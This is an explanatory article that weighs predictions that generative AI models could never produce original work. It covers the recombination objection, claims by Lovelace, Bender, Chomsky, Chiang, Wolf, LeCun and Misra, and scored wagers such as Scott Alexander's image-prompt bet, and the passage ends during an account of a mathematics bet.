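# Predictions that generative models could never produce novel work, and how they turned out

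## The remix view and how its predictions are scored

A generative model is a computer system trained on large amounts of text, code, images or sound to produce new items of the same kind. ChatGPT runs on such models, as do programs that turn a written request into a picture or a song. Many critics hold that these models only recombine items in their training data. Based on this remix view, they or their readers predicted that models would never solve olympiad problems they had not seen, write programs that were not copies, find new mathematics, hold a long story together, or compose songs that people want to hear. Anyone can now compare many of these predictions with what happened, but the comparison takes some care because the same complaint can be true, false or empty depending on how its author worded it.

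### Training by prediction, then by checked answers

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The first stage of its training, as Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, describe it, is a guessing game. The training program takes a passage from a huge collection of text and has the model estimate which token comes next. After "The cat is on the", a good model gives "mat" a high probability. The model starts with random internal numbers, so its early guesses are no better than chance. After each guess the program nudges those numbers to make the token that really came next a little more probable, and it does this billions of times. To write, the model draws a token according to its probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole text is then a product:

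p(x₁, …, x_T) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(x_T | x₁, …, x_{T−1})

The score depends only on how well the model predicts existing text, not on truth or originality, so people understandably concluded that the output must be existing text, cut up and rearranged. For diffusion models, which make images by learning to remove noise from pictures, the worry can be stated mathematically. *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (Kamb and Ganguli, 2024) starts from the theoretical result that a model that performed its training task perfectly could produce only the pictures it had trained on.

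Developers have since added a second training stage, in which the target is a right answer. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model attempts a problem many times, and a program called a verifier automatically checks whether each answer is correct or how good it is, for instance by comparing a number with the known solution or running code against tests. In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek-AI (2025) had a model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero attempt each question 16 times. Each attempt's score was its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If four of the 16 attempts are right and only correctness counts, the right ones score about +1.7 and the wrong ones about −0.6, and training makes the right ones more likely and the wrong ones less likely. The model saw no human worked solutions at this stage. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics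 contest, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. During training, the reasoning it wrote before answering also grew longer, and it began to recheck steps and try other approaches.

Researchers disagree about whether this second stage gives a model any abilities it did not gain in the first. Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning. The later models solved more problems when given one attempt at each. But the earlier models solved more when given many attempts, with a problem counted as solved if any attempt succeeded, and they could already produce the later models' lines of reasoning. This evidence suggests that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model better at choosing among things it could already do.

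Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, got a different answer in a setting where they had generated all the training data. They trained a small model on rules for rewriting strings of letters, then gave it puzzles too long to solve one rule at a time within the space allowed. Before reinforcement learning, the model solved none of the 32 hardest puzzles in 1,024 tries each. Afterwards, it could reliably solve puzzles of this kind within 16 tries. It had combined known rules into valid shortcuts that never appeared as steps in its training data. For example, it combined "ae becomes c" and "bc becomes a" into "bae becomes a". The puzzle is artificial, though the central result also held for an ordinary language model simplifying logic circuits. I would give the result weight because the shortcuts are plainly recombinations, and the model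 could not in practice reach the solutions without them.

### The objection, step by step

The recombination objection is the argument from the remix view to the conclusion that models cannot produce original work. Written out, it runs:

1. Developers train a generative model to reproduce the patterns in its training data.
2. So whatever the model produces is a recombination of items in that data.
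3. A recombination of existing items is not original work.
4. So a generative model cannot produce original work.

The move from how a model trains to what it can produce is weaker than it looks. Millière and Buckner call it the Redescription Fallacy: a piano is a collection of hammers striking strings, and it does not follow that a piano cannot produce harmony. A critic who says that a model merely predicts tokens still has to show that a token predictor cannot do the thing in question. (They take the suspicion behind the objection seriously all the same, and treat pure memory retrieval as the hypothesis that evidence has to defeat.)

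The remix objection also depends on the size of the pieces being recombined. The blog post *What does it mean that AI is “remixing existing work”?* (2025) points out that combining one sentence each from Dickens, Shakespeare and Twain is regurgitation, while combining one word from each is just how language works. Every model output recombines words or letters, but so does every novel. Recombining whole sentences or recognisable chunks of pictures does look unoriginal, but models don't do only this. The objection holds only if there is one size of piece at which models do nothing but recombine and recombining is unoriginal, and its defenders rarely name one.

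Recombination and novelty can also go together. *Measuring Combinatorial Creativity in Large Language Models and Humans* (2025) traces the description of human invention as combination back to Jacques Hadamard's survey of mathematicians, scientists and composers. Kamb and Ganguli found that real image models avoid the pure copying that theory predicts because they work on small regions, and so combine patches of different training pictures into exponentially many new ones. Working on small regions cannot be the full explanation, because in *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity* (2026), models trained on the same 1,000 photographs of faces produced new faces, near-copies or blurs depending on their internal design, and results varied even among designs that worked on small regions.

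Defenders of the models often reply that all human culture is remix too, a position that the University of Cape Town's *Generative AI* (2026) attributes to the film-maker Kirby Ferguson. This may be true, but like the accusation that models only remix, it doesn't rule out any particular theorem, program or song. The remix view becomes a prediction only when someone names a kind of work that recombination cannot produce.

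In *On the Creativity of AI Agents*, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) use the philosopher Margaret Boden's three types of creativity: combining familiar ideas, exploring an existing style or field, and transforming a field so that previously unthinkable ideas become possible. They argue that current language models can combine and explore but not transform, and they give examples of what would count as transformation, such as a new programming paradigm, an unprecedented artistic style or a novel non-Euclidean geometry. They call testing for transformation in general an "open, and potentially unsolvable, problem", but their specific examples can be tested, at least roughly.

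### What a claim covers

An impossibility claim is that no model of a given type will ever do something, however large or well trained. A present-limit claim is only that the models existing when it was made could not do it. One later success refutes an impossibility claim but not a present-limit claim. For example, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists maths and science problems "that require novel insight" among the tasks that most experts agree AI cannot perform. That statement describes the systems of early 2026, so a proof by a newer model would make it out of date but would not show that it was wrong when published.

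Impossibility claims need stronger support than they usually get. In *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"* (2025), the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini compares them with the claim that no tower or hot-air balloon will reach the moon. Physics explains why towers and balloons can't get there, but nobody has found a comparable law for language models.

Claims also differ in whether they concern a bare language model, which only produces text, or the products people use, which add other software such as web search, tools for running code, or a verifier that rejects bad drafts. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) traces the slogan "just autocomplete" to a confusion between how a model trains and how the finished system behaves. If a model proposes ten thousand candidates and a verifier keeps the one that works, the two together have found something, but a critic who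 spoke only of bare models can fairly say that the prediction still holds. The same goes for a model working with a mathematician who supplied the key idea. Reinforcement learning blurs this distinction somewhat, since a verifier used throughout training may be absent when the model gives its answer.

### Four verdicts

A claim is refuted if a counterexample exists. It is standing if people have tried the test but nobody has produced a counterexample. It is open if the deadline or the test is still to come, and untestable if no result could count against it.

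Wording alone can change the verdict on a claim. Suppose a critic wrote about chess problems in 2023, when the available language models had produced only broken or copied positions. Then in 2026, a chess magazine accepts a problem that a new language model composed unaided.

| What the critic wrote in 2023 | Verdict in 2026 | Why |
|---|---|---|
| "No language model will ever compose a chess problem that this magazine accepts." | Refuted | One accepted problem is a counterexample. |
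| "Today's language models cannot compose a chess problem that this magazine would accept." | Standing | The claim concerns the models of 2023, which failed. |
| "No language model will ever compose a truly original chess problem." | Untestable | The critic can call any accepted problem a remix. |

If the critic had written that no language model would win the magazine's prize for 2030, the claim would be open. The untestable version would become testable if the critic said in advance what would count as original, such as a problem whose idea expert judges cannot find in any earlier one.

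A counterexample also has to be free of contamination, which is the presence of a test problem or its solution in the training data. A model can score well on a contaminated test by recalling answers instead of working them out. The usual protection is to test the model on problems written after its training cutoff, the date after which nothing entered its training data. The model cannot have memorised such a problem, though it might have memorised a very similar one, and a system with web access can look up later pages.

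Mossel (2026) argues in *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism* that claims of machine reasoning are not refutable in Karl Popper's sense until developers release their training data, training code, models and transcripts. The major commercial developers do not publish their training data, and an apparent discovery may already be there in another language or formulation, where a search would miss it. Without the full transcript, outsiders also cannot tell how much the human user contributed. I think Mossel is right about old questions whose answers could be in an obscure paper, but the claim is too strong for questions that nobody had posed before the model's training cutoff. A critic can still dispute whether the model reasoned about a new question, but can hardly say that it looked up the answer.

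### Hazards of scorekeeping

Whoever scores predictions also chooses which ones to score, and can easily pick the silliest. For *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, an audit of a widely cited AI sceptic, the software engineer Dan Luu had ChatGPT list Zitron's predictions without favouring right or wrong ones. Luu then read the posts behind them, dropped predictions that were unfalsifiable or nearly tautological, and scored only those that had resolved. Luu also disclosed personal leanings and corrected one entry after a reader objected. One prediction Luu left out was that OpenAI would either collapse or raise a lot more money. A Reddit user had scored it as a failure, although OpenAI did raise the money.

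Paraphrase tends to make people's claims sound stronger than they were. Luke Muehlhauser (2016), writing for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, traced famous early AI forecasts to their sources. He found that Herbert Simon's 1960 line about machines doing "any work that a man can do" came with a list of jobs in which people would keep the advantage. A 1970 article in *Life* quoted Marvin Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence within three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it, and the article got other things wrong, including Alan Turing's first name. Carlini still repeated the quotation as fact in 2025.

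People also change their standards after seeing a result. Carlini's remedy is to commit in advance to a limit that models will not pass, and to admit error if they pass it. Around 2021, Carlini predicted that next-token training would not give coherent answers longer than a few paragraphs, and this turned out to be wrong. Good limits are hard to define. Carlini suggests that "can't generate new knowledge" may be the last such limit, but concedes that it is hard to state formally because most new things apply old ideas to different problems. Changing a standard can still be reasonable. Some early AI researchers believed that a program able to play great chess would have captured the core of human intellect, and people who dropped that belief once machines played well had learned something about chess. The fair course is to mark the old claim refuted and score the new one separately.

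Mossel notes that failed attempts are rarely published, so a list of successes is poor evidence of how often a model succeeds. But a single success is still enough to disprove a prediction that models could never produce novel work.

Optimists have a poor record too, and a sceptic's failed prediction does not improve it. In 1957 Simon predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value. The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that machines would set off an explosion in science by 1978. Luu checked the futurist Ray Kurzweil's predictions and found an accuracy of 7%, while Kurzweil's admirers cite 86% for the same predictions.

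## What critics said models could not do

The claim that a computer can only give back what people put into it is older than any working computer. In 1843 Ada Lovelace described the Analytical Engine, a mechanical general-purpose computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished, in *Notes by the Translator*. She wrote that it "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and can do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". Punched cards controlled the engine's operations, and somebody had to work them out before punching the cards. Lovelace wrote that the engine could work through a piece of mathematics to the end but had "no power of anticipating any analytical relations or truths".

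People usually quote the first of these lines without the rest of the notes. Lovelace also thought that the engine "might compose elaborate and scientific pieces of music" if someone could express the relations between notes as operations. She noticed that people could invent arbitrary formulas, run them on the engine and get results they would not otherwise have thought of, though she considered this little more than a philosophical amusement. So she expected new output, and ruled out only that this engine, as then designed, would find a truth nobody had directed it towards.

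Turing (1950) agreed that Lovelace's evidence gave her no reason to expect more. But he pointed out that the Analytical Engine was in principle a universal computer, so with enough storage and speed it could have imitated any later machine that learned for itself. He then answered two broader versions of the objection, neither of which Lovelace had written. The first was that a machine can "never do anything really new", and he asked in reply who could be certain that their own original work had not grown out of what they were taught. The second was that a machine can never "take us by surprise", and he replied that machines often surprised him, mostly because he had calculated carelessly. Surprise is therefore a poor test of originality, because it can come from the user's own mistakes.

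Turing's better argument was that people wrongly assume that anyone who learns a fact immediately knows all its consequences, and so they see no merit in working those consequences out. Every theorem is in some sense already contained in the axioms, but mathematicians still count a proof as a discovery.

Near the end of the paper, Turing returned to Lovelace's objection. He compared a machine that only reacts to the ideas people give it to a piano string that sounds when a hammer strikes it and then goes quiet. He asked whether one idea could instead set off a whole theory in a machine, as a neutron sets off a chain reaction in an atomic pile above critical size. He proposed educating a simple "child machine" with a reward signal that made the preceding behaviour more likely to recur, which is roughly what developers now do in reinforcement learning. Lovelace's argument that a machine can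 only do what people order it to do does not apply well to such a machine, because nobody works out its steps in advance. Modern critics therefore argue that a model is limited by its training data rather than by its orders.

### Meaning, explanation and art

The best-known modern phrase, "stochastic parrot" ("stochastic" means governed by chance), comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021). The paper described a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data "without any reference to meaning". Emily Bender, a linguist, told Tech Brew (2021) that the metaphor was partly a warning to readers, because English speakers automatically attach meaning to well-formed English and so easily come to believe that the computer is saying something. The paper recommended weighing environmental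 and financial costs first, documenting training data carefully and pursuing research other than building ever larger models. It did not predict that models would fail at proofs, programs or novels.

The argument behind the phrase comes from an earlier paper by Bender and Alexander Koller (2020). Gyges summarizes the argument in *Polly Wants a Better Argument* in order to attack it. Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation M ⊆ E × I between expressions (E) and communicative intents (I), which are always about something outside language. A model trained only on text is given the expressions but never their pairings with intents. In their thought experiment, an octopus taps the telegraph cable between two islands. It could learn which signals tend to follow which, but it could not help an islander build a coconut catapult.

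Gyges objects that the definition already contains the conclusion, so that "No empirical observation could falsify this". That seems right about meaning, but the catapult example is a prediction about behaviour, and Gyges answers it by noting that models trained only on text can explain how to build one. Gyges also disputes "haphazardly", citing Huh and colleagues (2024), who found that text-only and image-only models develop similar internal representations, and that the similarity increases as the models grow. Bender and Koller conceded that a learner who sees code together with unit tests, which are small checks that a program behaves as intended, has partial access to the code's meaning. Reinforcement learning against a verifier gives models a lot of that kind of access. Their argument about form alone therefore applies much better to a model after its first stage of training than to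 the models people now use.

Bender has kept to the narrow reading of the phrase. In *Stochastic Parrots*, a May 2026 post, Bender called it one of several attempts to make vivid what models do when they synthesise text, and denied ever having said that "AI is a stochastic parrot". A machine-made proof does not refute Bender and colleagues, because they did not predict that models could never produce one.

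Noam Chomsky, Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull came closer to a prediction in *The False Promise of ChatGPT*, a March 2023 *New York Times* essay. They argued that a mind explains as well as describes and predicts, and that explaining something requires working out what could not be the case. A program that absorbs any pattern equally well, they said, has no grounds for ruling anything out. They concluded that the predictions of machine learning systems "will always be superficial and dubious" and that ChatGPT and similar programs are "constitutionally unable to balance creativity with constraint". The words "always" and "constitutionally" make these claims of impossibility, though a critic could call almost any success superficial.

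They also made claims that could be tested. They wrote that ChatGPT might well misread "John is too stubborn to talk to" as meaning that John refuses to talk. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson tried the sentence within days, and ChatGPT interpreted it sensibly from context. The critics also wrote that such programs learn languages that are impossible for humans as easily as those that are possible. In *Mission: Impossible Language Models* (2024), Julie Kallini and colleagues trained small models on English scrambled by unnatural rules, and the models learned it less well than ordinary English. These results weaken the critics' reasons more than their conclusion, since a model could favour natural languages and still explain nothing.

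In *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web* (*The New Yorker*, February 2023), the science fiction writer Ted Chiang compared the model to a compressed photograph. He argued that it keeps the gist of the web's text, loses the exact wording and fills the gaps by interpolation, as image software estimates a missing pixel from its neighbours. As evidence, he noted that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, failed to add long numbers, which a program that had worked out the rules of addition could do. He predicted that OpenAI would try hard to keep model-written text out of GPT-4's training data, and he suggested judging a model by whether its makers would train a successor on its output. His claim was about the models of the time, and it came with a usable test. DeepSeek-AI has since trained smaller models on solutions that DeepSeek-R1 wrote, so some model output has passed that test.

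In his second essay, *Why A.I. Isn't Going to Make Art* (August 2024), Chiang argued that art "results from making a lot of choices", and that someone who asks for a long story in a short prompt has made only a few. In his view, the model has to supply the rest, either by averaging the choices of other writers, which makes the story bland, or by imitating one writer, which makes it derivative. He allowed that people could make art with these tools if they made enough choices themselves, and gave the example of the film director Bennett Miller, who generated more than 100,000 images to arrive at 20 for an exhibition.

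He ended with a different claim, that language requires an intention to communicate and that people bring meaning into the world by living among others, "something that an auto-complete algorithm can never do". No story could refute this, because a reader's delight in a story is not evidence that anyone intended it. His claim about blandness is testable, because readers who don't know where a story came from can say whether it is dull, and editors can say whether it is derivative.

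### Discovery

In 2023 the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel asked why models that had memorised nearly the whole body of human knowledge had not made "a single new connection that has led to a discovery". Many people working on AI took the question seriously. Patel said that even a moderately intelligent person who knew that much would notice that two things cause the same symptom and see a possible cure. The economist Alex Tabarrok, who reprinted the question in the Marginal Revolution post *Dwarkesh's Question*, had first joked, "I think they have, we just haven't asked them." By February 2025 Tabarrok was less sure, and Patel said he had received no good answers.

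Patel's question is hard to answer for people who defend models by saying that human invention is also recombination. If people invent by combining known things, a system that knows so many things should have invented something. But Patel was describing the models of the time and made no prediction. If anything, he said we should expect more of them.

In *LLM Daydreaming*, the essayist Gwern attributed models' lack of major new ideas to two missing faculties. Developers freeze a model's internal numbers after training, so it cannot learn from its own work, and Gwern knew of no person with that kind of amnesia who had ever produced a major novelty. A model also thinks only when someone prompts it, whereas people also have ideas unprompted, such as in the shower. Gwern did not claim that models could never produce novel work, and proposed a remedy in which a program draws two random facts from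 a store, one model looks for a link between them, and another judges whether the link is interesting. The interesting links are then added to the store. Nearly all pairs would yield nothing interesting, so this might multiply the cost of running a model by up to 20.

Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, gave the most careful version of the complaint in March 2025. In *The Einstein AI model*, he responded to a forecast by Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, that AI would compress a century of discoveries into five to ten years. Wolf had been an excellent student but was shocked to find himself a mediocre researcher, because he could answer any question a teacher set but found it hard to doubt what he had learned. He thought developers were training models to be the same kind of student. They measured progress with hard tests that had known answers, whereas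 Copernicus had to go against everything in his "training dataset". He wrote that models were "mostly doing 'manifold filling' at the moment", meaning they filled the gaps between things people already know.

He later gave Fortune (2025) a reason more closely tied to how models work, saying that in most great discoveries and works of art, people want the most interesting item rather than the most likely one.

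Wolf qualified his claim with "at the moment", and he wrote in a postscript that he was "quite convinced" that AI would soon produce a proof more elegant than the best mathematicians' proofs. He would not count such a proof as the equivalent of Einstein's work. He compared it to move 37, a famously unexpected move by DeepMind's program AlphaGo in a 2016 match of the board game Go, which he called a straight-A student's answer to a question already set by the rules of Go. The equivalent of Einstein would be inventing Go, or connecting unrelated fields of mathematics to open a new one. He also proposed testing whether a model that has not seen a recent discovery starts asking the right questions.

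Most people saw a shorter version of Wolf's argument. Slashdot's headline, *AI Isn't Creating New Knowledge, Hugging Face Co-Founder Says* (2025), left out both the expected proof and the high bar. Several readers replied that most human inventions also combine existing techniques, or that AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, had already produced new knowledge. Wolf's essay addresses the point about human inventions, since his complaint was about which questions models generate. AlphaFold is a specialised system, and Wolf was writing about language models.

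Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, went further that month. Asked Patel's question on the Big Technology Podcast, he said to expect discoveries from AI but not from large language models, which in their purest form "really are incapable of inventing new things". He said language models could retrieve known solutions. Machines would eventually be able to solve new problems that someone else had specified, "but not with current LLMs", and he expected that asking good questions would take them longer.

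LeCun argued that solving a new problem means searching through possible solutions and checking each one, and that a language model has no mechanism for this. Engineers can add one by having the model write many answers and a separate system pick the best. LeCun compared this to writing programs by generating instructions more or less at random and testing which ones work. He said people search using a mental model of the situation rather than words, as when they imagine rotating a cube. This is a serious argument about efficiency, but it doesn't establish that a model with an added search can't find anything new. A wasteful search with a reliable check still succeeds if each try takes little enough computation and some of the candidates are good.

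LeCun repeated the argument in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a published conversation with James Manyika of Google. He said that "There's no search in a pure LLM" and that systems which generate many candidates and select among them are "no longer pure LLMs". This distinction makes his claim narrower than it sounds, but he had drawn it in March 2025, before most of the results that would have given him a motive to narrow his claim. He also said that AI systems would for a long time work like diligent research assistants, perhaps better than their bosses at solving individual problems, while people decided what to work on. He had no doubt that machines would one day match humans in every domain, including science.

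Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, made the boldest testable prediction. In *Language models*, Misra (2025) asked readers to imagine a language model trained on physics from before 1915 and given unlimited computing power. "It will never derive Einstein's relativity", he wrote. He argued that it could refine Newton's approximations and connect existing results creatively, but could not reject absolute time, because that takes a new conceptual structure. The title of a podcast episode from the same week, *Columbia CS Professor: Why LLMs Can't Discover New Science* (2025), omits his concession about connecting results.

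Misra's claim rests on a mathematical picture, which he explained in The a16z Show's *What's Missing Between LLMs and AGI* (2026). Imagine a table with a row for every possible prompt and a column for every token, where each cell holds the probability that the token comes next. After "protein", both "synthesis" and "shake" are likely, and whichever one appears changes everything that follows. With 50,000 tokens and prompts of 8,000 tokens, the table would have 50,000⁸⁰⁰⁰ rows, so a model can only hold a compressed approximation of it. As a prompt grows, the model updates its expectations by Bayes's rule:

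p(h | e) ∝ p(e | h) × p(h)

Misra and his colleagues trained small models on tasks too large to memorise but simple enough for the right probabilities to be calculated exactly. One type of model, the transformer, which is the design behind today's language models, matched those probabilities to within about a thousandth of a bit.

Bayes's rule gives the argument its strongest form. If a hypothesis starts with probability zero, no amount of evidence can raise it, so a model that has no place for curved spacetime will always treat the odd orbit of Mercury as an anomaly. But the experiments do not show that relativity starts at zero. A standard language model gives every token a nonzero probability, so it gives every text one too, including Einstein's papers. With unlimited computing power, it would eventually write them by chance. The claim worth testing is that a model would not find the theory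 in any feasible number of tries, or would not recognise it if it did.

The test's cutoff date is also too late, because Einstein rejected absolute time in 1905, in special relativity, and Hermann Minkowski united space and time in 1908. Physics "from before 1915" therefore already contains the step that Misra said a model could not take. In the 2026 conversation he proposed a cutoff of 1911 or 1916 and quoted the central equation of general relativity, which suggests that he means that theory instead. Neither version of the test would work on an ordinary commercial model, because its training data covers Einstein's theories.

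By then the computer scientist Donald Knuth had reported that a language model helped solve a problem about Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Misra said on The a16z Show that this supported his view. The model found solutions for one odd number after another, with its notes updated after each, but then it got stuck and Knuth had to supply the general proof. That description is fair, but it commits Misra to more than the Einstein test does. If the general proof was the part that needed a human mind, then a model that writes such a proof unaided has done what Misra said models could not do.

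### Who was committed to what

| Statement | Type | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Lovelace, 1843 | Present-limit, about one engine | Nothing that a later machine does |
| Bender and colleagues, 2021 | Claim about meaning, with no prediction about novel work | No output |
| Chomsky and colleagues, 2023 | Impossibility, loosely worded | Reliable and deep predictions, if critics agree on what "deep" means |
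| Chiang, 2023 | Present-limit | Developers choosing to train new models on model-written text |
| Chiang, 2024 | Impossibility about art and intention; a testable claim about short prompts | No output for the first; for the second, a story from a short prompt that judges find neither bland nor derivative |
| Patel, 2023 | Present-limit, put as a question | A discovery that models had already made by then |
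| Wolf, 2025 | Present-limit | A new field or paradigm that a model of that time proposed |
| LeCun, 2025 | Impossibility for pure language models; present-limit for the rest | A new solution from a model with no separate search or selection |
| Misra, 2025 | Impossibility | Relativity from a model that trained only on earlier physics |

Under these readings, a language model that solves a hard new problem counts against LeCun's claim if it works without outside help. Such a result does not affect Bender's or Wolf's claims, or those in Chiang's second essay, and Wolf would say he expected it. That does not make these claims true, or even useful, because someone deciding whether to rely on a model for research learns little from a claim that no research result could affect.

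Documents like these are good evidence of what an author believed at the time, including the concessions that headlines drop, but poor evidence of how many people agreed. These authors all had an audience and a reason to choose their words carefully, while most people who believe that AI can only remix have never written down what would change their minds. In the comments on Slashdot's report of Wolf's essay, one reader called it blatantly obvious that language models create no new knowledge, another thought that completely new concepts would need "some serious breakthroughs", and a third said that chatbots already invented good game levels around rules no one had used before. Commenters on a technology site are not a sample of the public, so counting their posts would not show how common each view was.

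## Wagers with terms fixed in advance

A few people wrote down what would change their minds, and some of them bet money on it. A wager is better evidence than an essay because both sides agree on the wording and the deadline before anyone knows the result. But the wagers on generative models were messier in practice. One bettor declared victory almost three years early, and another conceded more than three years before the deadline.

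### Marcus's prompts

In January 2020, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of language models, published a list of sentence openings that GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, had completed badly. Anyone could give the same prompts to a later model because the wording was fixed, though the list was not a bet. The blogger Scott Alexander reprinted most of the prompts in *My Bet* (Alexander, 2022). GPT-2 counted two trophies plus one more as five. It wrote that a person who grew up in Mykonos speaks fluent Creole, and that one from Hamburg speaks fluent English. Marcus concluded that the model's knowledge was "superficial and unreliable" and that it was time to consider investing in other approaches.

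Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis did the same to GPT-3 in August 2020. In one of their prompts, a thirsty person with a bad cold absentmindedly pours a teaspoon of grape juice into some cranberry juice and drinks it. GPT-3 continued the story with "You are now dead."

In June 2022 Alexander gave these prompts to an updated GPT-3. It correctly answered five of nine that GPT-2 had failed, or seven on a lenient reading. He scored it 4.5 out of 6 on prompts that the original GPT-3 had failed. He also tried examples similar to the GPT-2 prompts, to check that OpenAI had not just added Marcus's prompts to the training data. The following year a forum user tried 15 of the GPT-3 failures on GPT-4, which answered all of them correctly.

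These reruns make the newer models look a little better than they should, because they started with prompts that GPT-3 had failed. A model's output is partly random, so GPT-3 itself might get some of those prompts right on a second attempt. Davis and Marcus (2022) reported in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3* that their original test consisted of 157 runs on about 80 examples, with 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers. A fair comparison would repeat all 157 runs with the newer model, including those that GPT-3 got right.

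In *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, his reply to Alexander, Marcus argued that what matters is whether the same general kinds of failure recur, regardless of whether models get particular sentences right. He offered to bet that he and Davis would find many failures within a day of getting unrestricted access to GPT-4. Alexander declined because he also expected them to find many. They disagreed about whether one model's mistakes reveal a limit of the whole approach. Marcus's lists were accurate about the models he tested, but they were poor evidence of such a limit, since larger models of the same general design later answered most of the prompts correctly.

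### Five pictures

Alexander had also complained that DALL-E 2, OpenAI's image generator, muddled complicated requests, and he guessed that a few months of research would mostly fix this. A commenter called Vitor disagreed and offered to bet. He wrote that "the very heart of the issue" was the system's inability to understand meaning where this required "an actual internal world model". "Truly solving this issue seems AI-complete to me", he added, meaning as hard as building a machine with general human intelligence.

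The skill in dispute is compositionality, roughly the ability to build or understand a whole in terms of its parts. DALL-E 2 could draw an astronaut, a fox and lipstick, but when someone asked for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, it put the lipstick on the astronaut. This failure fits oddly with the remix view that such systems can only recombine, because the requested pictures are recombinations by design.

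Alexander's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* (2025) gives the terms of the $100 bet. On 1 June 2025, Alexander would choose the best image model the two could access, and they would generate ten images for each of five prompts. Alexander would win if at least three of the prompts each produced at least one image correct in every detail. Gwern, the essayist who later wrote *LLM Daydreaming*, would settle any disagreement.

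| Prompt, in short | DALL-E 2, June 2022 | Imagen, Sept. 2022 | DALL-E 3, Jan. 2024 | Imagen 3, Dec. 2024 | GPT-4o, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stained glass: woman in a library, with a raven on her shoulder that holds a key | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Oil painting: man in a factory, looking at a cat in a top hat | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Digital art: child in a desert on a llama that has a bell on its tail | No | Disputed | No | Yes | Yes |
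| 3D render: astronaut in space, holding a fox that wears lipstick | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Pixel art: farmer in a cathedral with a red basketball | No | Disputed | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The disputed entries date from September 2022, when Alexander published *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*. Google's Imagen did not produce images of people, so he had replaced the humans in the prompts with robots. He counted the cat, the llama and the basketball as correct. Readers objected, and Edwin Chen of Surge, a company whose staff grade AI output, had his team review the pictures. They accepted only the cat. The llama had no clear bell on its tail, the robot did not look enough like a farmer, and the ball was more orange than red. Alexander agreed to wait. Prediction market users later gave a 62% chance that Chen would find a winning model by the end of 2023, but in January 2024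 he judged DALL-E 3 to be one picture short of winning. Alexander assigned the December 2024 scores himself.

Alexander announced the final result on 8 July 2025. GPT-4o had drawn all five scenes correctly, and Gwern agreed, although he accepted the ball as red only after allowing for the picture's yellow tint. Vitor conceded but complained that Alexander had changed the terms slightly and had published, withdrawn and republished his claims of victory without ever consulting him. Alexander admitted this in *Open Thread 390* and apologised. The change of terms did not affect the outcome, because by then image models could draw people.

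The pass rule was generous. Suppose a model gets any given scene right only one time in ten. The chance of at least one correct image in ten is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65

and the chance of managing that for three or more of the five prompts is about 77%. So a model that was usually wrong could easily have won Alexander the bet. GPT-4o got every scene right on the first try, which is much stronger evidence than the rule required.

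Marcus accepted that Alexander had won, but not that image models had mastered compositionality. In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap* he called it "a stupid bet" and said he had stayed out of it because a model can memorise anything and developers can build training data to fix any known problem. The five prompts had been public for three years, so contamination was a real possibility. GPT-4o then failed four times in a row when he asked it for five characters on a stage: a one-armed person, a five-legged dog, a three-headed bear, a child carrying a donkey and a doctor carrying a bicycle without wheels.

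Contamination cannot be the whole explanation, though. Marcus himself reported that GPT-4o correctly drew a nightclub scene in which a scientist balanced a red basketball on a blue frisbee, which was not one of the five prompts. Alexander also pointed to new prompts of similar difficulty that worked, but he had already conceded that GPT-4o failed on a much harder one, with a fox, a basketball, a newspaper headline, a raven and a key. Marcus's stage scene is hard for a different reason. Dogs in training pictures nearly always have four legs, so the model has to go against a strong pattern as well as put the parts together.

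Vitor's prediction, as the two men wrote it down, is therefore refuted. His reason for it could still be right, since a model that draws the scenes correctly may have acquired some kind of internal world model. Marcus made a new prediction, which is still open, that "limitations inherent in LLMs" would keep clear counterexamples easy to find until at least the end of 2027.

### A paper worthy of the *Annals*

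Drawing a fox to order is a long way from original research, which was the subject of a bet between the mathematician Daniel Litt and Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize. Litt works on number theory and algebraic geometry at the University of Toronto. In March 2025 he was mocking inflated claims about AI on social media when Besiroglu proposed a wager. According to Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills* (2026), Besiroglu staked $250 and Litt three times as much. At those odds Litt came out ahead on average only if the chance of success was below 25%:

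0.25 × $750 = 0.75 × $250

He thought AI would quite likely be involved in a top paper by 2030 but was "quite unlikely" to produce one on its own. He did not claim this was impossible, and in the same conversation he said models would probably do high-quality research within a couple of decades.

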